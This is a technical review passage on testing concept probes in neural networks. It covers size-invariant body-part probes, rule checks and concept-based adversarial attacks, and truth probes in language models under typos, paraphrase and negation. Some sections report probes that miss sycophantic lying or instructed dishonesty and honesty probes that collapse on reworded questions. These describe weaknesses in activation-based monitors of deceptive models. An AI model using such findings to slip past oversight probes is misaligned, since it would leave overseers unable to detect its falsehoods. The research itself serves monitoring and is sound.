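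When the transfer test fails and the refit test succeeds, as in Case 2, the label is still present in the activations but lies along another direction. For example, in the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, probes reached an AUC above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they were trained on. But probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

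A single probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction existed all along and that training on one kind had failed to find it. The two-dimensional example is some reason for caution. A probe with direction (1, 1), which adds the two numbers, scores positives 2 and negatives −2 in both A and Case 2, even though the concept occupies a different coordinate in each. A joint probe may therefore have found a shared representation, or it may have added up several separate ones. The interventions by Ying and colleagues don't settle which, since pushing activations along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one kind of truth improved them.

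An AUC well below 0.5 in a transfer test means that the probe still separates the classes, at least in part, but ranks them in reverse. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on statements made under an instruction to play a dishonest person, where true statements counted as lies because they broke the instruction. On ordinary statements, the probe's AUC was about 0.28. If a change should reverse the concept, as negation should, a reversed ranking is the correct result.

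When there are many flips but little loss of transfer AUC, as in Case 3, the problem is probably the threshold. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes probes that estimate, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a problem. Probes trained on English could still rank many problems in nine other languages by difficulty, but the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Mishra and colleagues likewise found that their probes' raw scores were poor estimates of the probability that an answer was correct. This problem is comparatively easy to fix, because the scale can be reset with a modest number of labelled examples from each condition, without learning a new direction.

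None of the three cases has a refit loss. A refit loss would appear if positives and negatives both moved to one point, say (0, 1), where no probe could separate them. In a real model, it means that a newly trained linear probe detects the concept less well in the changed condition. The information may be gone, it may have taken a form that a straight boundary cannot capture, or the new probe may have had too few training examples.

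Each of the five measures can mislead on its own. Raw distance is largest in Case 1, where nothing is wrong with the reading. The flip rate is 50% in both Case 2 and Case 3, so it does not distinguish a new direction from a shifted threshold. Transfer AUC and the cosine are perfect in Case 3, although the probe mislabels every negative, and refit AUC is perfect in all three cases. The flip rate, transfer AUC and refit AUC together are enough to distinguish these cases, and raw distance and the cosine then help locate what moved.

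## Concept checks in image recognition networks

A simple invariance test checks whether an image network treats a concept the same way at different distances. A pedestrian's leg is still a leg when it is further from the camera and covers far fewer pixels. Schwalbe, then at the automotive supplier Continental, ran this test on AlexNet and VGG16, which assign one label to a whole image, and on the larger Mask R-CNN, which finds individual objects. She wanted to know whether the networks favoured people at one distance, which would be a safety problem in a car.

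### Body parts at different sizes

A convolutional layer in an image recognition network produces a grid of activations, one for each patch of the image. Schwalbe trained linear probes for five body parts (leg, arm, foot, hand and eye) and applied each probe at every grid position to map where the body part appears. Her labels came from MS COCO, a photo collection in which annotators had marked people's joints. She marked arms and legs with lines between joints, and hands, feet and eyes with points.

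The photographs do not include distance data, so she estimated each person's height in the image from the lengths between joints, standard body proportions and an assumed real height of 1.7 metres. Three groups had enough examples: people whose full height would span 0.2 to 0.38 of the image ("far"), 0.38 to 0.71 ("middle") or 0.71 to 1.33 ("close"). Each body part had more than 10,000 training annotations in these groups.

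Schwalbe first scored the probes trained on people of all sizes on each size group separately. The score was the area where the predicted and true maps overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. This measure penalises errors on small objects more than on large ones. If a probe places a 20 by 20 pixel square one pixel too far to the left, it scores 0.90, but the same error with a 4 by 4 square gives 0.60. Scores differed between the groups, but Schwalbe judged the differences to be no larger than this penalty would explain. She did not measure this, so the probes could still be modestly weaker on distant people.

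Her second comparison is more informative because it holds the size group fixed. She trained a probe on only one size and compared it on that size with the probe trained on all sizes. If the network represented small legs differently from other sizes, the specialised probe should have done better. It sometimes did worse, so at least part of the representation must be shared across sizes.

The concept directions mostly supported this reading. In the best-performing layers, each one-size direction had a cosine above 0.7 with the all-sizes direction, and the "far" direction deviated most. But no weighted sum of the one-size directions reproduced the all-sizes direction, and none had a cosine above 0.95 with it. Schwalbe concluded that the representation of body parts is "mostly size invariant".

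Whether 0.7 is high depends on how much a direction varies when the concept stays the same. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, trained the same probes 15 times from different starting conditions. For probes that average over image positions, which have one weight per channel like Schwalbe's, the mean cosine between repeats was 0.86 to 0.98 across ten layers of the object detector YOLOv5. For probes with a separate weight for every channel and position, it was only 0.35 to 0.71. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found, for stripes, zigzags and dots, that more training examples also make the direction more stable, and Schwalbe used many. A cosine near 0.7 in her study would therefore probably mean that size changes the direction somewhat.

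Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also compared ordinary probes with deliberately misled ones, which were trained without examples of the concept. The two kinds of probe still had directions with an average cosine of 0.62, and the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44. Similar directions can therefore result from similar surroundings. Schwalbe's probes are less prone to this problem because they had to locate the body part and used the same weights everywhere in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that both features bring a probe closer to its intended concept.

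"Mostly size invariant" seems a fair description of these three networks. Training a probe on far people and testing it on close ones would give stronger evidence, because the all-sizes probe was trained on every group, which guarantees some of the similarity.

### The number three in unrelated images

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests whether changing the number shown from two to three shifts a network's activations in the same direction across different kinds of images. The researchers used handwritten digits, hands with raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. A person can read "three" from all of them, though they have almost nothing else in common. The researchers repeated the test with nine other changes, such as clean to dirty and young to old, on 46 networks.

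Within one set of images, they paired every "two" with a "three" so that the total distance between the paired activations was as small as possible. The pairs approximate matched pairs that differ only in number. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a difference $\Delta$, and averaging the differences in set $S$ gives a direction $\bar{v}_S$. Direction consistency measures how well this direction fits the pairs in another set $S'$:

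$$\text{DC}(S, S') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_t^{S'}, \bar{v}_S\right).$$

When $S$ and $S'$ are the same set, each pair is compared with an average that excludes it. The baseline uses randomly drawn pairs.

The consistency beat the baseline in 99.1% of tests within a set but in only 52.2% between sets, and in 46.9% between sets for the step from two to three. Most of these networks therefore have a direction for "three rather than two" in each kind of image, but the direction often differs from one kind to another. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of sets did no better than chance. In CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, all 12 did better than chance. DINOv3, which trained without labels or captions, fell in between. Its directions for dots, fingers and spheres had something in common, but its direction for digits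 differed, which makes sense because a written 3 is a symbol and does not show three objects.

Beating the baseline is only weak evidence of a shared direction, however. For CLIP, the values were only 0.08 to 0.29 between sets, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within sets. Directions from individual pairs vary widely around their average, which lowers all these values. Dividing a between-set value by the within-set value for the target images roughly corrects for this variation and estimates the cosine between the two average directions. For CLIP, the estimates are about 0.4 between dots and spheres, 0.35 between digits and fingers, and 0.15 between dots and fingers, so the directions are related but far from identical. The estimates are higher for SigLIP, another network trained on captions, at about 0.7 between dots and spheres and 0.45 between digits and fingers.

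The result also depends heavily on the concept. The direction from "dog" to "horse" carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests, and the direction from "young" to "old" carried over between faces and hands in 94.6%. The direction from "dry" to "wet" carried over in only 18.3%. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that shape and wrinkles remain visible across the image sets, whereas the network has to recognise number and cleanliness in quite different subject matter. The success with age and animals is therefore weaker evidence of abstraction, because a shared visual cue would be enough to produce it.

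They also used the directions as probes, training them on one set of images and classifying images from another. Accuracy rose with the consistency between sets (a rank correlation of 0.77 for number). They first used five labelled images per class to move the threshold to the middle of the new set, so a simple shift in scores could not cause a failure. Networks with stronger directions within sets also tended to have stronger ones between sets. Training that sharpens a concept may also make it more general, but a correlation across existing networks can't establish that.

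### Concept readings as terms in logical rules

The checks so far test one concept as the image changes. A tester can also compare different concepts in the same image, because concepts constrain one another. If a probe finds a leg at some position in a detector's activations, the detector should also detect a person there.

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, turned this into a rule that they evaluated at every pixel:

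$$(\text{eye} \lor \text{arm} \lor \text{wrist} \lor \text{leg} \lor \text{ankle}) \rightarrow \text{person}.$$

Probes supply the terms on the left of the rule, and the detector's output supplies "person". Like a metamorphic relation, the rule can be checked without knowing the correct answer, so it works on unlabelled images. A violation suggests that the detector has found part of a person but missed the whole person, which could happen when a parked car hides the rest of the body.

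Probe scores can be converted to values between 0 and 1 and used as degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, which replaces "and", "or" and "if" with arithmetic. Fuzzy logic has several versions, all of which agree with ordinary logic when the values are exactly 0 or 1. In the table, $a$ is the truth value of "body part", $c$ is the truth value of "person", and the last column applies the rule with $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.3$.

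| Logic | $a$ and $c$ | $a$ or $c$ | if $a$ then $c$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+c-1)$ | $\min(1, a+c)$ | $\min(1, 1-a+c)$ | 0.50 |
| Gödel | $\min(a, c)$ | $\max(a, c)$ | $\max(1-a, c)$ | 0.30 |
| Product | $ac$ | $a+c-ac$ | $1-a+ac$ | 0.44 |
| Ordinary, threshold 0.5 | both true | either true | false only if $a$ is true and $c$ false | 0 |

Ordinary logic would also give 0 for $a = 0.51$ and $c = 0.49$, which hardly conflict. The product version gives 0.74. For the arithmetic to make sense, a probe value of 0.8 should mean that the concept is present about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore calibrated the probes, which brought small but consistent gains.

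Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule as an alarm for people missed by Mask R-CNN and by EfficientDet D1, a smaller detector. The alarm reached an AUC of 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.85 for EfficientDet on individual pixels, but only 0.63 and 0.70 on whole images. They say that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors, which somewhat overstates how well the image-level alarm works. They counted 27.7% of the test images as faulty, so an alarm on every image would have an F1 score of 0.43 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught). The best version for Mask R-CNN scored 0.47. The strictest alarms on EfficientDet were more useful because at least 95% of them were right, but they caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

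Fuzzy logic itself added little once the researchers had tuned the alarm threshold, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it raised Mask R-CNN's F1 score from 0.15 to 0.30. It is therefore most helpful when no labelled data is available for tuning.

A broken rule may also result from an error in the probe rather than the model. On Mask R-CNN, the leg probe's maps had an overlap score of only 0.33 with the true maps, and the wrist probe's only 0.18. One way to distinguish probe errors from model errors is to inspect the worst violations by hand. The researchers did this and found that Mask R-CNN confused the features of people with those of animals and puppets, and that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were slightly covered.

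### Proving a rule within a region

This kind of alarm tests a rule on one image at a time, and the next image may still break it. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that rules hold for every activation in a region. Under one of their rules, if the network predicts "truck", then "wheels" must be stronger in the activation than "ears".

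The study examined ResNet18, a classifier with ten classes such as truck, car and ship, and took its concept directions from CLIP instead of from labelled images. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. The average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" gives a direction $q$ for "metallic". The researchers fitted a map $z = Mh + d$ to bring ResNet18's activation $h$ for each image as close as possible to CLIP's vector for that image. They measured a concept's strength in an image as the cosine between $z$ and $q$. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images.

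The proof works by searching for a counterexample. The region is a box, which sets a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each of the 512 numbers in the activation. Let $g_k(h)$ be ResNet18's score for class $k$, and let the directions $q$ have length 1. A solver then maximises $\varepsilon$ subject to

$$l_i \le h_i \le u_i, \qquad g_{\text{truck}}(h) \ge g_k(h) \text{ for every other class } k,$$

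$$z \cdot q_{\text{ears}} \ge z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}} + \varepsilon.$$

The last condition compares two cosines, but both have the length of $z$ in the denominator, so it cancels and the condition is linear in $z$. The class scores are also linear in $z$, because only one linear layer lies between the activation and the output. The problem is therefore a linear program, which a solver can solve exactly, in this case within seconds. If no activation in the box satisfies the conditions for a positive $\varepsilon$, the rule holds throughout the box. Otherwise, the largest $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the rule can fail.

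A successful proof covers every image that ResNet18 labels "truck" and whose activation lies in the box, including images nobody has tested. This is much more than any sample of matched pairs could show. But the proof does not cover activations outside the box, and it applies to "wheels" and "ears" only as the map and the captions define them. If the direction for "wheels" actually responds to roads, the proof is about roads. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge this, and they validated the map by checking that concepts had the expected order on test images. For trucks, they mostly did, except in comparisons with "text".

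Choosing the box was the hardest part. The researchers' largest boxes covered the full range of each number in the activations, from lowest to highest, across all images that ResNet18 labelled "truck". Such a box contains many combinations of values that no photograph would produce, and rules failed there, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real image. Violations shrank when the researchers built the boxes from correctly labelled images only, and again when they divided each class into ten or eleven groups with similar activation patterns. No rule failed in three of these small boxes, but each contained a single activation, so the proof amounted to checking one point. The researchers conclude that "properties hold only in small regions".

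### Searching for an input that breaks a rule

The opposite approach is to start from a real image and look for a slightly altered version on which the network breaks the rule. This is a variant of the adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to an input that makes a network give a wrong answer. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposed attacking rules about concepts instead. Its example is a traffic-sign network and the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign". An attack may find an altered stop sign that the network still labels "stop sign" even though the probe for "octagonal" no longer fires. A behavioural test would miss this violation because the label is still correct.

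Formally, let $f(x)$ be the network's answer for image $x$, let $c(x)$ be the probe readings, and let $\varphi$ be a rule that holds for $x$. A concept-based property attack looks for the smallest change $\epsilon$ that falsifies the rule:

$$\min_{\epsilon} \lVert \epsilon \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \big(f(x+\epsilon),\, c(x+\epsilon)\big) \text{ violates } \varphi.$$

Fuzzy logic makes the search practical because it gives the rule a numerical truth value that varies mostly smoothly with the pixels. The attacker can then compute which pixel changes lower this value fastest. Existing attack programs need little modification.

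Dankworth and Schwalbe also prove a theorem about the search space for attacks on rules of the form "if $\alpha$, then the answer is $l$", where $\alpha$ might be "red and octagonal" and $l$ "stop sign". To break such a rule, an altered image must satisfy $\alpha$ and receive an answer other than $l$. An ordinary attack on $l$ requires only the second condition. The answers that can result from breaking the rule are therefore a subset of those that can result from an ordinary attack. A matching result holds for attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer.

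The proof is correct, but its result is limited. A smaller set of successful changes doesn't make any of them easier to find, and the smallest change that breaks the rule must be at least as large as the smallest one that changes the answer. The theorem is also of little use in the most interesting case. Breaking "not octagonal implies not stop sign" leaves the answer "stop sign" in place, so it would not count as a success for an ordinary attack on that answer, and the two sets do not overlap.

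The practical benefits were still a hypothesis in 2025. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, tested them by retraining five networks on equal parts of clean and attacked images. They used handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with rules such as "a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, red and carries the stop symbol". On real signs the octagonal shape and the word "STOP" always occur together, so a probe trained only on real images could not learn to tell them apart. The researchers therefore generated more than 7,000 artificial signs with mixed features, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

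In the most telling experiment, the researchers pasted a small coloured rectangle into every traffic-sign image, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the colours and ignore the signs. They compared retraining on ordinary attacks with retraining on rule-breaking ones. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs.

| Network | Original images, no retraining | Original images, ordinary attacks | Original images, rule attacks | Attacked images, ordinary attacks | Attacked images, rule attacks |
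|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

Either kind of retraining removed most of the damage. Retraining on rule attacks added a further 0.005 to 0.020 on three of the five networks. ResNet-8's gain of 0.020 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.04 to 0.05. The vision transformer's gain is more convincing. As a control, the researchers also retrained on images altered to satisfy the rules better. This gave roughly the same scores as retraining on ordinary attacks, so the direction of the attack seems to matter a little. The last two columns show that networks retrained on rule attacks were less robust to ordinary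 attacks than those retrained on ordinary attacks, and the vision transformer was much less robust. This comparison favours the networks retrained on ordinary attacks, since they were tested on the kind of image they had trained on.

Retraining also undermined the probes, which Dankworth and colleagues did not refit to the changed network. On the traffic signs without rectangles, the F1 score of the "circle" probe in VGG-16 fell from 1 to about 0.46 after the network was trained on rule attacks. Training on ordinary attacks had the same effect. The network may have lost the concept or only moved it to another direction, and only refitting the probe would show which. Researchers therefore cannot use the old probes to certify that the retrained network follows the rules.

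Dankworth and colleagues also point out a gap in the rules themselves. A rule of the form "if octagonal, then ..." holds automatically whenever the probe does not detect an octagon, so a network that ignores shape and relies on coloured rectangles can score very well on compliance.

The same paper applies the method to program code. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, to classify C functions as vulnerable or not, and added probes for five concepts, such as a risky memory operation and a bounds check. The probes had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95. The rule was, roughly, that a risky operation without the proper checks implies a vulnerability. The researchers then altered the functions in ways that don't affect a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables and inserting comments or dead code. On average, about 27,000 altered functions per run changed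 the model's answer, but only about 2,500 changed the truth value of the rule. Retraining on the functions that changed the rule's truth value gave an F1 score of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the original model and 0.42 after retraining on those that changed the answer. The improvement over the original model is within the variation between runs, while the drop after retraining on changed answers is larger and varies far more from run to run.

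## Statements reworded or negated

Truth is a good concept for internal checks on language models because a statement can be reworded without changing whether it is true, and adding "not" can reverse its truth. A probe for truth should therefore give the same reading for a reworded statement and the opposite reading for a negated one.

### Typos, odd word order and perplexity

Haller and colleagues tested whether ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, still separate true from false statements when the text becomes strange. They used four datasets. True-False contains short factual sentences about topics such as cities and animals. The other three contain questions, which the researchers joined to candidate answers, one at a time, to form statements. MMLU contains exam questions, OpenBookQA often requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

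The statements were altered in five ways. Software inserted one to five typos, or added stray punctuation marks at intervals of 5 to 25 characters. Another program rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character, as in "Much to learn, you still have." The other two changes were negation, which reverses the labels, and machine translation into French and Spanish.

To place such different edits on one scale, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ it is

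$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity here stands in for how little a statement resembles the training text, which most developers keep private. OLMo's training text is public, and the substitute held up fairly well there. Versions of True-False with higher perplexity tended to contain token sequences that were rarer in the training text (a correlation of −0.69).

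For each model and dataset, the researchers plotted AUC against average perplexity, with one point per version of the dataset, and fitted a straight line. A flat line means the model separates true from false statements equally well however unusual the text is. They refitted the probes for every version, so a change in the concept's direction alone would not lower the AUC.

The study used a linear probe, a non-linear probe (a small neural network), and an output-based measure called P(True). For P(True), the prompt contains six solved examples, followed by a question about whether the statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B".

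On the original True-False statements, all three measures had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, and their AUCs fell as perplexity rose. The paper's main text gives slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). Its appendix swaps the values for the two probes, and the table follows the appendix. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the two slopes differ by less than their standard errors, which are 0.07 or 0.08.

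| Llama 3 model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The 70B model's activations were the least robust of those tested with the non-linear probe, while P(True) became somewhat more robust with scale. Haller and colleagues infer that larger models may have more brittle representations. But a model computes its answers from its activations, so if the 70B model's answers still separate true from false, that information must be somewhere in its activations.

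The probes may have used the wrong layers or the wrong token. The researchers tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, these cover the second half of the network. The 70B model has 80 layers, so they tried none between layer 28 and about layer 72. The probes also read the statement's last token, whereas P(True) gives the model more text to process after the statement.

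The paper calls the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't go below −1, and the 70B model's slope on MMLU is −5.30. The slopes are therefore useful only for comparisons within the paper, and even there a slope near zero may mean that the probe never worked. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 on unaltered statements. The same problem may explain why Gemma 3 4B appears to be the most robust model. Its linear probe has slopes of 0.00 on all four datasets, with standard errors of 0.00, as one would expect if the probe performed at chance throughout.

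The paper also reports two very different MMLU slopes for the 8B model's non-linear probe, −1.76 and −0.53. The first comes from 11 topics that the researchers chose partly to save computing time, and the second apparently comes from all topics. Three of the 11 are high-school history topics with unusually long questions. Their slopes, between −1.8 and −2.0, are among the steepest of any topic, which probably explains part of the gap.

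The 8B model's activations were no more robust on MMLU questions it had answered correctly. When the researchers kept only those questions, AUC was higher throughout but fell at a similar rate, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for the full set. Evidently, a model can answer a question correctly in the usual format and still separate true from false less well when the text is damaged.

It is unclear how much of this reflects brittle knowledge and how much reflects damaged text. Random typing errors can garble the word on which a statement's truth depends, as when LLMorph turned "capital" into "apitpul". Five errors in a short sentence may remove information that no reader could recover. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their edits are artificial and that natural paraphrases would be a better test, but say that unusual paraphrases with the same meaning are hard to generate automatically.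 Perplexity does not fully explain the results either, since translation lowered AUC markedly without a measurable rise in perplexity.

### Natural rewording

The evidence on ordinary paraphrase comes mostly from transfer tests, and the results differ widely. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines five models trained to give wrong answers. A direction for "honesty", learned from the original wording of TruthfulQA questions, had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on that wording but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. The AUC fell to this range whether the paraphrases replaced words, rearranged the sentence, or came from translating the question into another language and back.

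*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a loss of only 7.2% for a probe that reads whether an answer is correct in Qwen2 7B, even though the test questions were also new. But the rewording was very mild, since templates just put phrases such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" in front of the same answer. Mishra and colleagues used a more realistic test, fully rewriting medical answers. This lowered AUC by about 0.10, which suggests that a collapse to near chance is not inevitable.

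Probe scores were near-perfect on the original wording but collapsed on the paraphrases. Without refitting the probes on the paraphrases and testing them again, the collapse doesn't show that the models had stopped representing honesty under the new wordings.

### Negation as a test of equivariance

A probe trained on simple affirmative statements can learn the wrong concept without making a single mistake. Take statements that place a city in a country:

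| Statement | True? | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France. | No | Yes |

Truth and matching always coincide in the first two rows, so a probe could classify those statements perfectly by tracking either one. Only negated statements can distinguish the two, because adding "not" should flip the output of a probe that tracks truth but not the output of one that tracks whether Paris goes with France.

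*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that early truth probes did not generalize to negated versions of their data, even when the training set included negated statements.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a truth probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. They trained linear probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly.

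A simple model explains the reversal. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The product $tp$ is then 1 when the city and country match and −1 when they don't. Suppose the part of the activation that matters is

$$h = t\,g + tp\,q,$$

where $g$ is a general truth direction and $q$ is a direction for matching. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a split of this kind in 2024, and called $q$ the polarity-sensitive direction. On affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is $2(g+q)$, so a difference-of-averages probe points along $g+q$. On negated statements, that difference is $2(g-q)$. The old probe therefore separates true from false negated statements by

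$$(g+q)\cdot 2(g-q) = 2\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2\right).$$

If matching is stronger than truth, this number is negative and the ranking reverses. If the two are equally strong, the probe can't separate the negated statements. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, matching explained about 0.38 and general truth about 0.10. At layer 12 both explained about 0.33, and in later layers general truth dominated. The model seems to compute whether Paris belongs with France first, and how "not" changes the claim only later.

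Under this model, a possible remedy is to balance the training set with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so that the $q$ terms cancel in the averages and the probe points along $g$. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation. Balancing can't help much where $g$ is close to zero, which may be why some early probes failed despite being trained on negated examples.

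Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topic for Llama 2 7B, on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is plausible, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as success. They also probed the 8B model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found truth and matching equally strong. The result for that model might have been better at a later layer.

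When Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, AUC did not fall, although P(True) did worse. They conclude that the earlier failures came from the probes and that the underlying representations are robust to negation.

A refit test alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose a model ignored the word "not" and represented only whether the city and country match. A negated statement is true exactly when they don't match, so a new probe trained on negated statements would learn to read this signal backwards and could score perfectly. A refit test can show that damaged or reworded text still carries the label, but for negation the tester needs one probe that gives the right answers on both affirmative and negated statements.

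In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), refitted probes scored at or near the maximum at detecting whether negated geographic statements were true. This held in six model families, both before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements did much worse on negated ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Their sensitivity scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.18 and 0.16, which means they mostly ranked false statements above true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learn from example dialogues, the corresponding AUCs were about 0.69 and 0.98.

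Laubrock interprets the refitted probes' perfect performance as evidence that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result in their answers. Alternatively, at the position he probed, the two base models may have represented little more than whether the city and country matched. In that case, the change of sign after fine-tuning would reflect a change in the representation as well as in how the model uses it. Laubrock interprets the affirmative probes in a similar way, suggesting that the base models' general truth direction encoded this match and ignored the negation.

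### Polarity-aware probing

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) built a check that uses both sides of a negation at once. They used pairs of statements about social groups, one safe and one harmful. In some pairs, one statement negates the other, while in others the two express opposing views in different words, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead."

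The probe comes from a method called contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. The researchers append "Yes" and "No" to each statement and train a linear probe that gives each version a value between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ is the value with "Yes" and $p^-$ the value with "No", training minimises the average of

$$\left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term pushes the two values to add up to 1, and the second pushes them away from both being 0.5. The researchers treat the values as the model's degrees of belief, though probe readings may not be degrees of belief.

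Each pair of statements yields four values: $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the safe statement, and $\bar p^+$ and $\bar p^-$ for the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so $p^+$ should be close to $\bar p^-$, and $p^-$ close to $\bar p^+$. Polar Consistency measures the departure from this pattern:

$$\text{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p^+ - \bar p^-)^2 + (p^- - \bar p^+)^2\right]\cdot \text{sign}(p^+ - \bar p^+)\cdot\text{sign}(\bar p^- - p^-).$$

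Despite its name, values near zero are best. A negative value means that the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$\text{CI} = p^+\bar p^+ + p^-\bar p^-.$$

Lower values are better. Sadiekh and colleagues made up the examples in the first three rows below to illustrate the measures, and the last row follows from the formulas.

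| Pattern | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | $\bar p^+$ | $\bar p^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefers safe | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| All values equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither measure is enough by itself. A probe that cannot tell the statements apart gets a perfect PC of 0, and the example with no clear preference has a lower CI than the consistent example. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore also report how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements.

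The 16 models tested had 110 million to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Accuracy reached 0.75 in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. The median CI in the larger models' layers that reached this accuracy was 0.41, which indicates a real but fairly weak preference. A probe would have the same CI if it gave the safe statement 0.71 and the harmful one 0.29, with complementary values for "No".

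The data prevent the shortcut that undermines a refit test on negated statements alone. "Not" appears in about half of the safe statements and half of the harmful ones, and the statements in each pair share most of their other words. A probe therefore has to combine the topic with the presence or absence of "not" to do well.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average, while switching from negated pairs to reworded ones changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The measures evidently respond to the meaning of "not" rather than to an extra token. The control is less informative about how well the models understand negation, because using "ttt" removes the difference in meaning that a model could use to tell the two statements apart.

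### Truth across kinds of statement

A probe that handles rewording and negation may still fail on subjects it wasn't trained on. Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. The failures with sycophantic lying and with true statements made under an instruction to be dishonest therefore came from changes in a statement's purpose, not its subject.

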